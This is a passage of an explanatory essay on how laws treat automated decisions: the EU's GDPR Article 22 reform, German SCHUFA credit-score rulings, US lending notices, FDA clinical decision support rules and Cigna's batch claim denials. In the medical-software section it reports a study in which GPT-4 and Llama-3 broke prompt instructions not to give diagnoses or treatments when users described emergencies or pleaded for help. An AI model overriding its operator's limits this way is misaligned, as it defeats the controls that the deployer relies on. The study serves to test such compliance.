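Like Colorado's act, the UK's requires no check before the decision. If the software closes a driver's account by mistake, the driver may win it back but will have lost income in the meantime. Whether the EU's system is better than the UK's depends largely on how much of the review the EU requires is real. If most of it is nominal, UK workers lose little and gain a notice. The Uber ruling shows that one company failed to prove its review, but not how common such failures are.

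### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a much smaller change in the same direction. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data laws, would have replaced the right in Article 22 with a statement that organisations may make solely automated decisions "only where" one of the three existing exceptions applies. It would also have let them use the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision.

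The first change would have kept the general ban, because "only where" still forbids everything outside the exceptions, but the text would no longer have stated it as a right. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, therefore overstates the change when it objects that the Commission wanted to abandon the ban. The second change matters more. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* points out that it could make automated decisions easier to justify in contractual settings, which include most work. Under the current guidance, Uber would struggle to argue that its contracts with drivers make fully automated dismissal necessary, since its own staff could investigate. Under the Commission's wording, the fact that staff could investigate would no longer have counted against Uber, though it would still have had to show that the decision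 itself was necessary for the contract.

The Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate, first rejected the rewrite. Its draft of 20 February 2026, *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), left Article 22 unchanged. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the deletion and urged governments not to reopen the question. Within two months, several governments had requested a new version, which appeared in the Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note of 17 April. This version keeps the right and the "structure of the prohibition", while an accompanying recital, which guides interpretation, repeats the Commission's point about contracts. The Council's June note, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), records no further change to either text.

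| Version | Starting point | Can a contract justify full automation if a person could decide? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, in force | A right that regulators treat as a ban | Rarely, according to regulators' guidance |
| Commission proposal, November 2025 | Full automation only in listed cases | Yes |
| Council draft, February 2026 | GDPR text unchanged | As in the GDPR |
| Council drafts, April to June 2026 | The right, with listed exceptions | Yes, according to the recital |
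| UK act, 2025 | Full automation allowed with safeguards, except for most uses of sensitive data | No contract needed |

None of the EU versions defines "solely", so a company could still avoid Article 22 by adding a qualified reviewer. As in the UK, a wider contract exception would give companies less reason to use nominal review, because more of them could automate openly and offer review on request.

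Another part of the package could affect nominal review more, because it concerns how workers discover it. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, notes that Uber drivers used requests for their data to defend their rights, and reports a European Trade Union Institute study that found the package would weaken the data rights of all workers in the EU. The Commission proposed letting companies refuse a request, or charge for it, if the person abuses the right of access "for purposes other than the protection of their data". A company might accuse a driver of such abuse for requesting data as evidence for a dismissal claim.

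The Council's drafts would instead require an abusive intention, but governments disagreed about how strong a company's proof must be. In June, they were still considering wording that would require only "reasonable grounds to believe" in such an intention. The Council's presidency warned that a lower burden of proof would affect people's exercise of their rights. A lower burden would also partly reverse the advantage the drivers had in Amsterdam, where the company had to produce the evidence.

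EU governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The European Parliament has yet to adopt its own and faces more than 1,000 amendments, according to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026). Negotiations on a final text cannot start until Parliament adopts its position, so the original Article 22 remains in force.

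## Credit: scores that banks follow, and duties that apply regardless

Uber ran both the software that flagged drivers and the team that closed their accounts. In consumer lending, a credit agency usually calculates a score and a bank uses it to decide on a loan. The agency can argue that it decides nothing, and the bank can argue that it considers much more than the score. In 2023, the EU's highest court rejected the agency's argument for cases where banks rely heavily on the score. American law has avoided most of this dispute since the 1970s, because lenders must give rejected applicants reasons whether the decision was based on a person's judgment, a score or both.

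### How a score became a decision

SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, predicts whether a person will repay a loan based on how people with similar characteristics have behaved. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, concerned a woman whom a lender had refused a loan. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to erase some of it. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions about contracts.

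If SCHUFA was right that Article 22 of the GDPR did not apply to its score, it did not owe the loan applicant an explanation of the score's logic, because the GDPR ties the right to that explanation to solely automated decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner agreed with SCHUFA. The applicant appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether Article 22 applied to the score.

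The Court of Justice held that the word "decision" in Article 22 is broad enough to include the calculation of a score. Nobody disputed that the calculation was automated. Whether the score had a significant enough effect for Article 22 to apply depended on how banks used it. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led a bank to refuse a consumer loan "in almost all cases". The Court of Justice accepted that finding and concluded that calculating the score is itself an automated decision where the bank "draws strongly" on the score.

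The Court of Justice also considered what would happen if the score counted only as preparation for the bank's decision. The agency would not have to explain how it had calculated the score, and the bank, which might have to, would generally not have the information. The Court saw a risk that Article 22 would be circumvented, so it treated the agency's calculation of the score as the decision.

The finding about refusals concerns only low scores. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications. It refuses 97 of the 100 applicants who score below its cut-off, and 270 of the other 900 because of low incomes or existing debts. This bank fits the court's premise, but low scores account for 97 of its 367 refusals, or about 26 per cent. The score is decisive for people below the cut-off and much less important for everyone else.

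### An agency covered by its customers' habits

In *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Nathan Genicot points out that whether a credit score is a decision now seems to depend on how the buyer uses it. The same score could be a decision if a bank relies on it alone, but not if the bank weighs it with other evidence. The scoring agency also has to inform people before it processes their data, when it may not know how a buyer will use the score.

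This reliance trigger is unusual because it depends on another company's conduct. An employer in New York can tell its own recruiters how much weight to give a score, but a credit agency can only ask its customers to rely on the score less, or to describe it as one factor among several.

A credit agency has much to lose if its score counts as a decision, as an Austrian case shows. A consumer applied online to an energy supplier, which confirmed the application and then rejected it about a minute later. datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* reports that the Austrian data protection authority reconstructed the process and found that no human took part in the rejection. In September 2025, the authority banned the credit agency KSV1870 from calculating scores on this person for automated decisions without the person's consent. The authority reprimanded the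 supplier for poor transparency but let it continue its automated screening, which the authority considered necessary for entering into a contract. KSV1870 could not use this contract exception because it had no contract with the consumer.

Lenders have their own duties if they use a score as a knock-out criterion. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* advises lenders that want to avoid a "determining role" to show that they assess the whole application and that the score only supports the result. It suggests that they record the score's weight relative to other criteria and possibly document human involvement. A German lender benefits from recording these weights if it expects a court to infer heavy reliance from a lack of records, whereas an employer in New York benefits from leaving them unrecorded. However, the records would show only the weight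 the lender says it gives the score, which may differ from the score's actual effect on decisions.

PayTechLaw's article is legal advice and does not report how many lenders changed their procedures. The limit it tells them to stay within is also hard to identify. Börsen-Zeitung's *The Schufa verdict is moderate, immoderate, substantial* mocks the judgment by listing dictionary synonyms for the kind of influence banks must avoid.

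### Who has to prove the score's weight

A rejected applicant cannot see how the bank made its decision, so a lawsuit can depend on who must prove what the bank did. German courts disagreed about this for almost three years. According to PayTechLaw, the regional court in Leipzig required only an abstract risk that the score would determine a decision. The court in Bayreuth presumed from SCHUFA's central role in the credit market that the score had a determining influence, found that SCHUFA had not rebutted this, and awarded the applicant €3,000. Appeal courts were stricter with consumers. OLG Nürnberg's *Hinweisbeschluss v. 24.06.2025* (2025) put the burden of proof on the consumer, and OLG München's *Hinweisbeschluss v. 14.07.2025* (2025) required the consumer to show that a particular decision rested at least largely on the score.

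The woman in the original case won in Wiesbaden in late 2025, more than seven years after the refusal. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that she had applied for a €5,000 loan from TeamBank, and that SCHUFA had given her a score of 85.96 per cent although its database held no record of missed payments. TeamBank rated that score as "significantly increased to high risk". The bank said the score was one factor among many, alongside income and debts, but the court found its reliance on the score sufficient, partly because TeamBank used a scorecard that SCHUFA had built for this one loan product. A lender that orders a custom score because the standard one predicts too poorly presumably intends to use it. A custom scorecard is useful evidence of reliance because an outsider can verify that it exists without knowing what a loan officer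 was thinking.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice, its highest civil court, settled the question of proof on 21 October 2026. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the leading case. SCHUFA had given a man a table of the scores it had sent to its customers over the previous year. Those sent to a single bank ranged from 2.13 to 22.43 per cent, and SCHUFA had not explained why. An appeal court in Dresden ordered a fuller explanation without asking whether any score had harmed him. The Federal Court of Justice overturned that order and sent the case back, because the GDPR requires SCHUFA to explain a score only if another company relied largely on it when deciding on a contract.

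The judges then made this condition much easier to prove. If a person shows that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that the company made an unfavourable decision at around the same time, the court will presume that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA rebuts this. SCHUFA cannot do so merely by pointing out that banks have a legal duty to assess creditworthiness themselves. The court reasoned that this duty does not show how much weight the score has in practice.

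In the example of the bank with 1,000 applicants, all 367 people it refused could use the presumption, but it would be wrong for the 270 (about 74 per cent) who were above the cut-off. SCHUFA would have to rebut it with evidence that mostly belongs to the bank, whereas Uber had to produce its own records in Amsterdam. Credit agencies therefore have a reason to require banks by contract to keep and share such records, and banks that want cheap and quick scores have a reason to resist.

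The ruling's presumption also comes too late to help someone who wants to correct a misleading score before applying. In *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, Hubrig (2026) welcomes the presumption but objects that people can see how their score was calculated only after missing out on a loan or a flat.

### What an explanation must contain

The Court of Justice ruled on what an explanation must contain in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22, 27 February 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency. The court held that she was entitled to learn which of her personal data the agency had used and how, in terms she could understand. A complex formula would not be enough, but the agency would not have to describe every step of the calculation. It might be enough to tell her how far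 different data would have changed the result.

An agency that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which weighs the agency's interests against the person's. An agency can therefore no longer settle the dispute just by calling its weights secret, as SCHUFA tried to do in 2018.

German courts have applied this standard in some detail. The Wiesbaden court required an explanation of the individual's own case. Abstract or general information is not enough, according to the court's press release, which IHK Saarland reproduces. SCHUFA must also rank the factors by their influence on the woman's score, according to PPC Land. Pfitzer reports that the Federal Court of Justice found a list of data types rated from "++" to "–" inadequate. SCHUFA would have to explain how it arrived at the ratings, how it weights the types of data against each other and, if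 scores differ widely, why.

These explanations cover how much each fact affected the score, but not how much the score affected the bank's decision. An applicant could learn that a new credit card lowered her score by 40 points and still not know whether that drop was why the bank refused her loan.

### Germany's new law and SCHUFA's new score

SCHUFA introduced a new score in March 2026. *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*, by Huertas, reports that it uses 12 published criteria instead of about 250 data points. People can add up their own points, up to 999, and see the same score that companies see. SCHUFA calls the reform voluntary, though Huertas notes that commentators thought the court rulings had made more transparency unavoidable. About a quarter of the companies that used the old industry scores had switched by March, and SCHUFA will supply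 the old ones until the end of 2028.

SCHUFA's published points are stated weights, and they can mislead readers about which criteria determine a bank's decision. A person with no payment problems receives 264 points for that criterion, the largest figure SCHUFA has highlighted. If nine in ten applicants have no such problems, they all receive the same 264 points, so criteria worth fewer points determine which of them a bank accepts.

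The German legislature went further with section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, in force since 20 November 2026. The text appears in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026). Section 37a allows companies that meet certain conditions to create and use scores for decisions about contracts, even where Article 22 would otherwise forbid this. They may not calculate the scores from health data, social media data, bank account transactions or addresses, among other things.

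In return, anyone who creates such a score must tell the person concerned, on request, which data and criteria it used, how it weighted the most influential ones, how meaningful the score is, and who received it. The company must keep the necessary information for a year. The person does not have to show that a bank relied on the score or that any harm occurred. This largely answers Hubrig's objection for scores used in contracts, but not for other automated assessments under the GDPR. The person can also contest a decision based on the score and have a human decide.

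This removes much of the incentive that the SCHUFA judgment created. An agency with legal permission to produce decisive scores gains little by persuading banks to call them minor, because it must disclose the weights either way. A bank may still deny that its decision was "based on" the score to avoid a human review, but the review requirement can apply even if the score was not the sole or main basis. Bitkom (2026), a technology industry association, criticized the draft in February, arguing that it raised legal and practical questions and failed to provide the legal certainty it was meant to provide. It particularly opposed the ban on address data.

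Section 37a is part of the German act that implements the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225). The directive adds a duty for lenders that also applies without proof of heavy reliance. If a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask the lender for human intervention, which consists of a clear explanation of the assessment, a chance to give a point of view, and a review of the assessment and the decision. If the lender used automated processing and rejects the application, it must also tell the consumer that it did so and that a human assessment is available.

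Under Article 22, a bank can avoid these duties by having a qualified employee make each decision, but under the directive they still apply if software contributed to the assessment. However, the directive does not require the reviewer to have any particular training, information or time, so a bank could respond to a request with a nominal review. The directive also covers only consumer credit, so the Austrian energy customer and the woman who wanted a phone contract would usually have to rely on the GDPR or on national laws such as section 37a.

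### American lenders owe reasons whoever decides

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act generally entitles a rejected applicant to specific reasons. Under Regulation B, the federal rule that implements the act, the lender must notify a consumer of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application, and must either give the principal reasons at once or explain how to request them. The lender may not simply answer that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards. The duty applies whether a loan officer, a statistical model or both produced the refusal.

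A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when a lender's refusal is based "in whole or in part" on a credit agency's report. The lender must name the agency, disclose any credit score it used and the main factors that lowered it, and tell the applicant how to get a free copy of the report and dispute errors. The lender must also tell the applicant that the agency did not make the decision. SCHUFA took the same position about its own role, and the Court of Justice rejected it. In America, the agency gains little from this position because, as Genicot notes, it must disclose credit scores and their key factors on request for a reasonable fee, however the scores will be used.

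The US Supreme Court read the words "in whole or in part" narrowly in *Safeco v. Burr* (2007). It held that an insurer had based a higher price on a credit report only if the report was a necessary condition of the increase. One customer in the case would have received the same offer if the insurer had ignored his credit score, so he was not entitled to a notice. The Colorado landlord in the earlier example could make a similar argument. Even under the widest common wording, then, whether a duty applies can depend on what the organisation would have done without the output.

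The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires American lenders to give applicants a statement of reasons whether or not a score was decisive. A lender could not escape this duty by adding nominal human review or misdescribing how it decides, so the duty gives it no reason to do either.

### When a score and a loan officer both take part

The official commentary on Regulation B specifies which reasons a lender must give if it combines scoring with human judgment. A lender might, for example, reject applicants who score below 600, send those between 600 and 650 to a loan officer for a full assessment, and give those above 650 a shorter human check.

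| Applicant's score | What happens | Where the reasons must come from |
|---|---|---|
| 580 | The lender refuses because of the score | The factors that the scoring system used |
| 640 | The score is inconclusive, and the officer refuses | Both the scoring system and the officer's assessment |
| 700 | The applicant passes the scoring stage, and the officer refuses | The factors that the officer reviewed |

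To write an accurate notice, the lender must know at which stage the application failed. That goes further than anything New York requires, and it prevents the lender from attributing the first refusal to its staff's general judgment. In most consumer cases, the lender must also keep the application and its notice for 25 months, so an examiner can compare them.

But the rule does not require lenders to state what percentage each reason contributed. The applicant with a score of 640 might receive two reasons from the scoring system and two from the officer, with no indication of which counted most. If the officer looked for faults because the score was poor, the notice would list the faults. The same could happen to an applicant with a score of 700, and her notice would not mention scored factors unless the officer had also reviewed them. Regulation B therefore requires the record to show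 the order of events and the principal reasons, but not how much the score actually counted.

Under the two American laws, an applicant can learn both why the score was low and why the lender said no, two questions that became confused in the SCHUFA case. Listing the main factors behind a credit agency's score satisfies the Fair Credit Reporting Act, but does not by itself satisfy the lender's duty to explain its own decision.

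### Generic reasons

American lenders have less reason to understate the role of a score, but they can still give unhelpful reasons. Being vague carries almost no risk for them, whereas a precise reason can invite a dispute or a discrimination claim. Regulation B includes a sample form with a checklist of phrases such as "length of employment" and "limited credit experience". The commentary says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and it does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

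Lenders also have some freedom to choose among reasons. The commentary accepts several methods, including two that compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average. One uses the average for applicants who barely passed, and the other uses the average for all applicants. The two can give different answers:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, barely passed | Average, all applicants |
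|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 60 | 75 | 95 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 45 | 50 |
| Recent credit applications | 30 | 35 | 45 |

This applicant falls furthest behind on length of credit history (by 25 points) when compared with people who barely passed, but on payment history (by 35 points) when compared with everyone. A lender that gave only the top reason could lawfully tell her either to wait a few years or to pay her bills on time.

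The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, tried to limit vague notices as lenders adopted more complex models. In 2022, it told lenders that they could not use a model that was too complex for them to give accurate reasons. In 2023, it added that ticking the closest item on the sample form is not enough if that item does not reflect the real reason. For example, a lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops would probably need to say more than "purchasing history". In November 2025, under new leadership, the bureau proposed amending Regulation B to end liability for practices that disadvantage a protected group without intent to discriminate. The proposal would not change the duty to give reasons, but it would make evidence about a lender's actual reasons more important to anyone alleging discrimination.

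An examiner can check a stated reason more easily than a claim about reliance, at least when a model made the decision. If a notice blames a short credit history, the examiner can enter a longer one and see how much the score rises. The same test does not work on a loan officer, who may not remember the application or know what influenced her. American credit law therefore still has the weakness common to all reliance triggers, but it affects the accuracy of a notice rather than whether the applicant gets one.

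European regulators have met the same problem where no one disputed that a company had relied on an automated output. In September 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 for giving boilerplate answers to people whose credit card applications it had rejected automatically, datenschutz notizen reports.

American law also has a threshold, which depends on the outcome of the application. A lender that offers a smaller or more expensive loan instead of refusing does not owe reasons under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act if the applicant accepts the offer. A separate notice about pricing based on credit reports partly fills this gap. Even an applicant who receives accurate reasons has no general right to have a person reconsider the decision, a right the Consumer Credit Directive now gives borrowers in Europe.

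## Medical software: exempt if the clinician need not rely on it

American lenders must give rejected applicants reasons however they reached the decision. A company that sells software to American doctors, by contrast, can often avoid review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal regulator of drugs and medical devices, if the software explains its advice well enough for a doctor to check it. If it doesn't, the software is usually a medical device, and the company may need FDA clearance or approval before selling it.

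The exemption depends on how the developer intends doctors to use the program. A hospital therefore cannot change the program's legal status by giving its output less weight, unlike an employer under New York City's hiring law.

### The four conditions

Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's guidance on the exemption, sets out four conditions. A program must meet all of them:

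1. The developer does not intend it to analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns or signals from monitoring equipment.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, and the developer does not intend the professional to rely primarily on them.

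A program that reads X-rays is therefore a device, even if it explains its output well. A program that gives medical recommendations to patients is also a device, although the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules against some of these programs.

Congress also allowed the health secretary to withdraw the exemption from a type of software by finding, after public comment, that it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The act requires a report every two years on the risks and benefits of exempt software. The FDA says the report draws on information available to the secretary, which may be limited because developers of exempt software do not have a device maker's duty to report malfunctions.

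### From the 2022 guidance to the 2026 revision

In September 2022, the FDA interpreted the exemption much more narrowly than in its 2019 draft, as the law firm Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance* explains. A program was now a device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options, calculated a patient's risk of a particular disease, or supported an urgent decision. The FDA's main concern was automation bias. It reasoned that clinicians are more likely to accept a single answer without looking further, and that they have no time to check when a decision is urgent.

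Another law firm's alert, King & Spalding's *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* (2022), objected that the agency had added conditions "found nowhere" in the statute. The objection is stronger against the condition on single recommendations than against the one on urgent decisions. The statute covers software that provides "recommendations" and does not require a list, but a doctor with no time cannot independently review a recommendation.

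According to a KevinMD commentary, *FDA loosens AI oversight* (2026), developers responded by diluting their outputs and offering several choices even when only one was clinically appropriate. This is plausible, but the commentary gives no figures. If it is right, a rule intended to make doctors think harder led to worse advice, since a doctor shown one suitable drug and two unsuitable ones might choose badly.

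The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and made a minor correction on 29 January. The table draws on a comparison of the two versions by the lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*.

| Feature | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Single recommendation | Device | The FDA will not enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions |
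| Risk score for a disease | Device | The FDA will not enforce the rules against some scores |
| Urgent decision | Device | Device |
| Explanation for the doctor | Detailed account of the method, data and testing | Summary of the general approach, in as much detail as suits the user |

The FDA chose not to enforce its requirements against programs that give a single recommendation, without deciding that they qualify for the exemption, and it can reverse that choice. Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) warns developers that this discretion is policy, not law, and may not survive a change of administration. Covington also notes that the FDA has not explained how a developer should determine when only one option is appropriate. In practice, developers will make that judgment about their own products.

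The boundary for risk scores is just as uncertain. The FDA will not enforce the rules against a program that predicts future heart problems from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but a program that predicts a heart problem within the next 24 hours needs review. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the guidance sets no cutoff between the two, so a developer with a 30-day prediction has to guess.

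### A sepsis alert under the four conditions

Suppose a company sells hospitals a program that searches patient records for signs of sepsis, a reaction to infection that can kill within hours, and alerts a nurse when it finds them.

The program meets the first condition if it uses laboratory results and vital signs that staff record on their rounds. If it analyses hourly readings of heart rate and blood oxygen, the FDA treats them as a pattern, which is enough to make the program a device. The second condition also requires the program to avoid such patterns. Laboratory results and occasional readings meet this condition because they are ordinary medical information.

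The alert fails the third condition because it gives a specific diagnosis and calls for action. It also fails the fourth, because a nurse who has minutes to act cannot review the basis of the warning, even if the company supplies a full page of reasons. The FDA's new leniency towards single recommendations applies only to programs that meet the other conditions, so it does not exempt the alert. The FDA lists this kind of alert among its examples of devices.

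Now suppose the company replaces the alarm with a morning list that ranks tests for doctors to consider for patients with an unexplained fever and links to the relevant guideline. The FDA's examples of exempt software include a ranked list of diagnostic tests based on a patient's symptoms, so the company can reasonably argue that the new version is exempt. But a doctor who sees two sepsis tests at the top of the list will infer that the patient may have sepsis, and may act as quickly as if an alarm had sounded. The FDA could answer that a list for patients who may have sepsis supports an urgent decision, whatever the company calls it, but it would first have to notice the product, which the company would not have submitted for review.

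### Intended and actual reliance

Two of the FDA's examples show how much the exemption depends on what the developer discloses. One program ranks chemotherapy drugs for a cancer patient, and the other ranks treatments for depression. Both use a database of clinical studies, and neither supports an urgent decision. The chemotherapy program is exempt because it identifies the full study reports, summarises how strong each study is, and shows which studies best match the patient. The depression program is a device because it leaves out the full reports and does not identify the closest matches. Its developer could probably make it exempt by adding this material, without changing its recommendations.

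The exemption does not depend on whether any psychiatrist reads the material. In both examples, the FDA assumes the clinician has enough time and training to assess the studies. It considers whether the task is urgent but not how busy the clinic is.

Suppose a doctor sees 20 patients a day and receives two recommendations for each, every one with a 600-word explanation. At 240 words a minute, reading all 40 explanations would take 100 minutes, which few doctors can spare. Reading 60-word summaries instead would take 10 minutes. The FDA's 2026 advice to avoid "information overload" may therefore lead doctors to read more of the explanations, although a summary gives them less information for finding a mistake.

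A developer could find out what doctors read by watching them use the program or recording which links they open. The FDA suggests that developers may need usability testing only "in some cases". Like the employer who could calculate a score's effective weight, a developer may prefer not to run such a test, in case it shows that nearly everyone follows the advice without reading the information behind it. A record of opened links also would not show whether doctors can spot bad advice, which researchers study by deliberately giving clinicians wrong recommendations.

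The exemption depends on the software's design, so it is easier to enforce than New York's hiring rule. An FDA official can read the label, look at the screen and check whether the studies are there. But an exempt program does not become a device even if a hospital's doctors approve every recommendation without reading it.

### Language models that give device-like advice

The developer of a general-purpose chatbot can argue that its product is not intended for medical use, and therefore is not a device and does not need the exemption. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a review of published research, notes that such models come with statements that people should not use them for clinical decisions, but the public increasingly does. Clinicians do too, according to *How AI’s Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*,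 an article from Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania.

Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024), in *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, tested whether instructions could keep large language models within the exemption. They told the versions of GPT-4 and Llama-3 available in May 2024 to act as a decision support tool in a doctor's office. They explained in the prompt that the tool had no FDA authorisation, so it must not replace a professional's judgment or give a specific diagnosis or treatment, especially in an emergency.

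The researchers then made three requests in each of five medical fields. They asked for advice on preventive care, then described an emergency such as sepsis or an opioid overdose, and finally posed as an intern who did not know what to do and pleaded for help. They ran each sequence five times, so each model gave 25 responses to each type of request. The table shows the share of final responses that broke the instructions.

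| Request | GPT-4 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 52% |
| Plea from an intern | 80% | 36% |

In four of its preventive care responses, Llama-3 displayed device-like advice and then replaced it with a refusal. In the sepsis scenario, GPT-4 recommended intravenous antibiotics and draining fluid from the abdomen, which only a trained clinician could do. The researchers judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate. That is hard to reconcile with their table of selected recommendations, which lists aspirin as Llama-3's suggestion for anaphylaxis and opioid overdose.

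The study, *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, appeared in a journal in March 2025. Both models are now old, and current ones may follow such instructions better. The instructions also reflected the 2022 guidance, and the FDA would now be lenient about some of the single recommendations that broke them. That change affects the emergency results less, because the FDA still treats software for urgent decisions as a device.

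The study shows that a company cannot rely on a prompt alone to keep a medical product based on such a model within the exemption. It does not establish that either model was legally a device, since that depends on what the developer intends and not on any particular answer. Perfect obedience to the prompt would not always be desirable either, because some of the forbidden advice was to give naloxone for an overdose or adrenaline for anaphylaxis, which an untrained bystander can and should do. Weissman and colleagues conclude that the FDA needs better criteria for such cases, and suggest that it might authorise general decision support instead of requiring a specific medical purpose for each product.

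A disclaimer is less convincing when the developer sells the product for health questions. Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, argue that the intended use of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service for consumers, includes diagnosing people from their symptoms and referring them for care. They consider it an unregulated medical device and want the FDA to intervene. By their reasoning, the FDA would infer a developer's intention partly from how people are likely to use its product. This would narrow the gap between intended and actual reliance and make developers answerable for uses they had discouraged.

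In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes it as a request for feedback without the force of guidance. The FDA proposes to judge risk by how autonomous the software is, from only informing to acting with full autonomy, and by how much harm could follow from relying on a wrong output. But Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the agency did not explain which functions count as devices, so the proposal leaves open which products would be regulated. In September, the trade publication MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

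### The case for the exemption

This exemption gives developers a reason to disclose their sources, methods and test results, whereas most reliance triggers give organisations a reason to hide how much an output counts. Doctors can then check a recommendation, even if many do not, and a reader who finds an error can warn others. According to Gonzalez and Newberger, the disclosure requirements in the 2022 guidance were "virtually impossible to meet". If that is right, some developers may have had little reason to try, so the lighter requirements could produce more explanations overall.

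The exemption also keeps simple tools on the market. The FDA's examples include programs that warn of dangerous drug combinations, remind doctors when a patient is due for a cancer screening, or flag duplicate test orders. Full review of every such program would be expensive and might deprive patients of useful warnings. In the European Union, by contrast, software that suggests a diagnosis or treatment is at least a moderate-risk device, according to *New regulatory thinking is needed for AI-based personalised drug and cell therapies*.

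However, none of the four conditions depends on how much harm a mistake could do. The exempt chemotherapy program could lead a doctor to choose a less effective drug. Gonzalez and Newberger agree that the FDA has sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software, but they worry that risk scores and likely diagnoses could endanger patients if nobody has properly validated them.

Supporters can reply that a licensed professional still makes the decision and answers for it. This argument works well when the software applies a published guideline, because a doctor can read the guideline and see whether it fits the patient. It works less well for a model trained on thousands of records, because a doctor may understand a summary of the training data and still be unable to tell why the model ranked one treatment above another. In *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software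 After 21st Century Cures*, Evans and Ossorio (2018) had already asked whether software could provide explanations that a doctor can understand.

Health care providers have started to resist this responsibility, at least for generative AI that the FDA regulates. Vaidya's *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026) reports that provider groups, commenting on the discussion paper, asked the agency to hold developers responsible for safety and performance, arguing that the companies that make the tools are best equipped to evaluate them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supported the two risk scales but asked the FDA not to apply the word "device" to software outside the legal definition. If the FDA accepted both requests, developers would be responsible for the software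 it reviews, but doctors would still be the main check on any software it doesn't review.

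## Health insurance: when the law requires a doctor to decide

The FDA exempts some software because a doctor can check its advice before treating a patient. American health insurers also employ doctors, and many states require one to review a claim before the insurer denies it on medical grounds. Adding a doctor doesn't exempt the insurer from these laws, but the insurer still saves money if the review is shorter. Lawsuits against Cigna and UnitedHealth, two of the largest insurers, concern how much of the decision their doctors made.

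### How Cigna's doctors signed denials in batches

In autumn 2021, a blood test confirmed that Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a vitamin D deficiency. One of Cigna's medical directors signed a letter refusing to pay the $350 bill on the grounds that the test was not "medically necessary". In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, used internal records and interviews with former staff to explain how Cigna produced such letters.

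Cigna's PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) list shows which tests and treatments it accepts for particular illnesses. Software flags claims in which the treatment does not match the diagnosis. According to former staff, medical directors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor said it took only 10 seconds to do 50 at a time.

The records showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At 15 minutes a case, the figure for meaningful review in the earlier cost comparison, the same denials would have taken 75,000 hours and occupied more than 200 doctors full-time for those two months. The doctor who signed van Terheyden's letter denied 121,000 claims in that period, which would take about 40 hours at the average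 speed. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it was "incorrect" that PxDx let doctors reject claims without examining them. According to the company, PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the correct diagnosis codes, and the reviews do not deny anyone care because they take place after treatment. ProPublica could not establish how many claims PxDx approved, so the 300,000 denials do not show how strict the list was.

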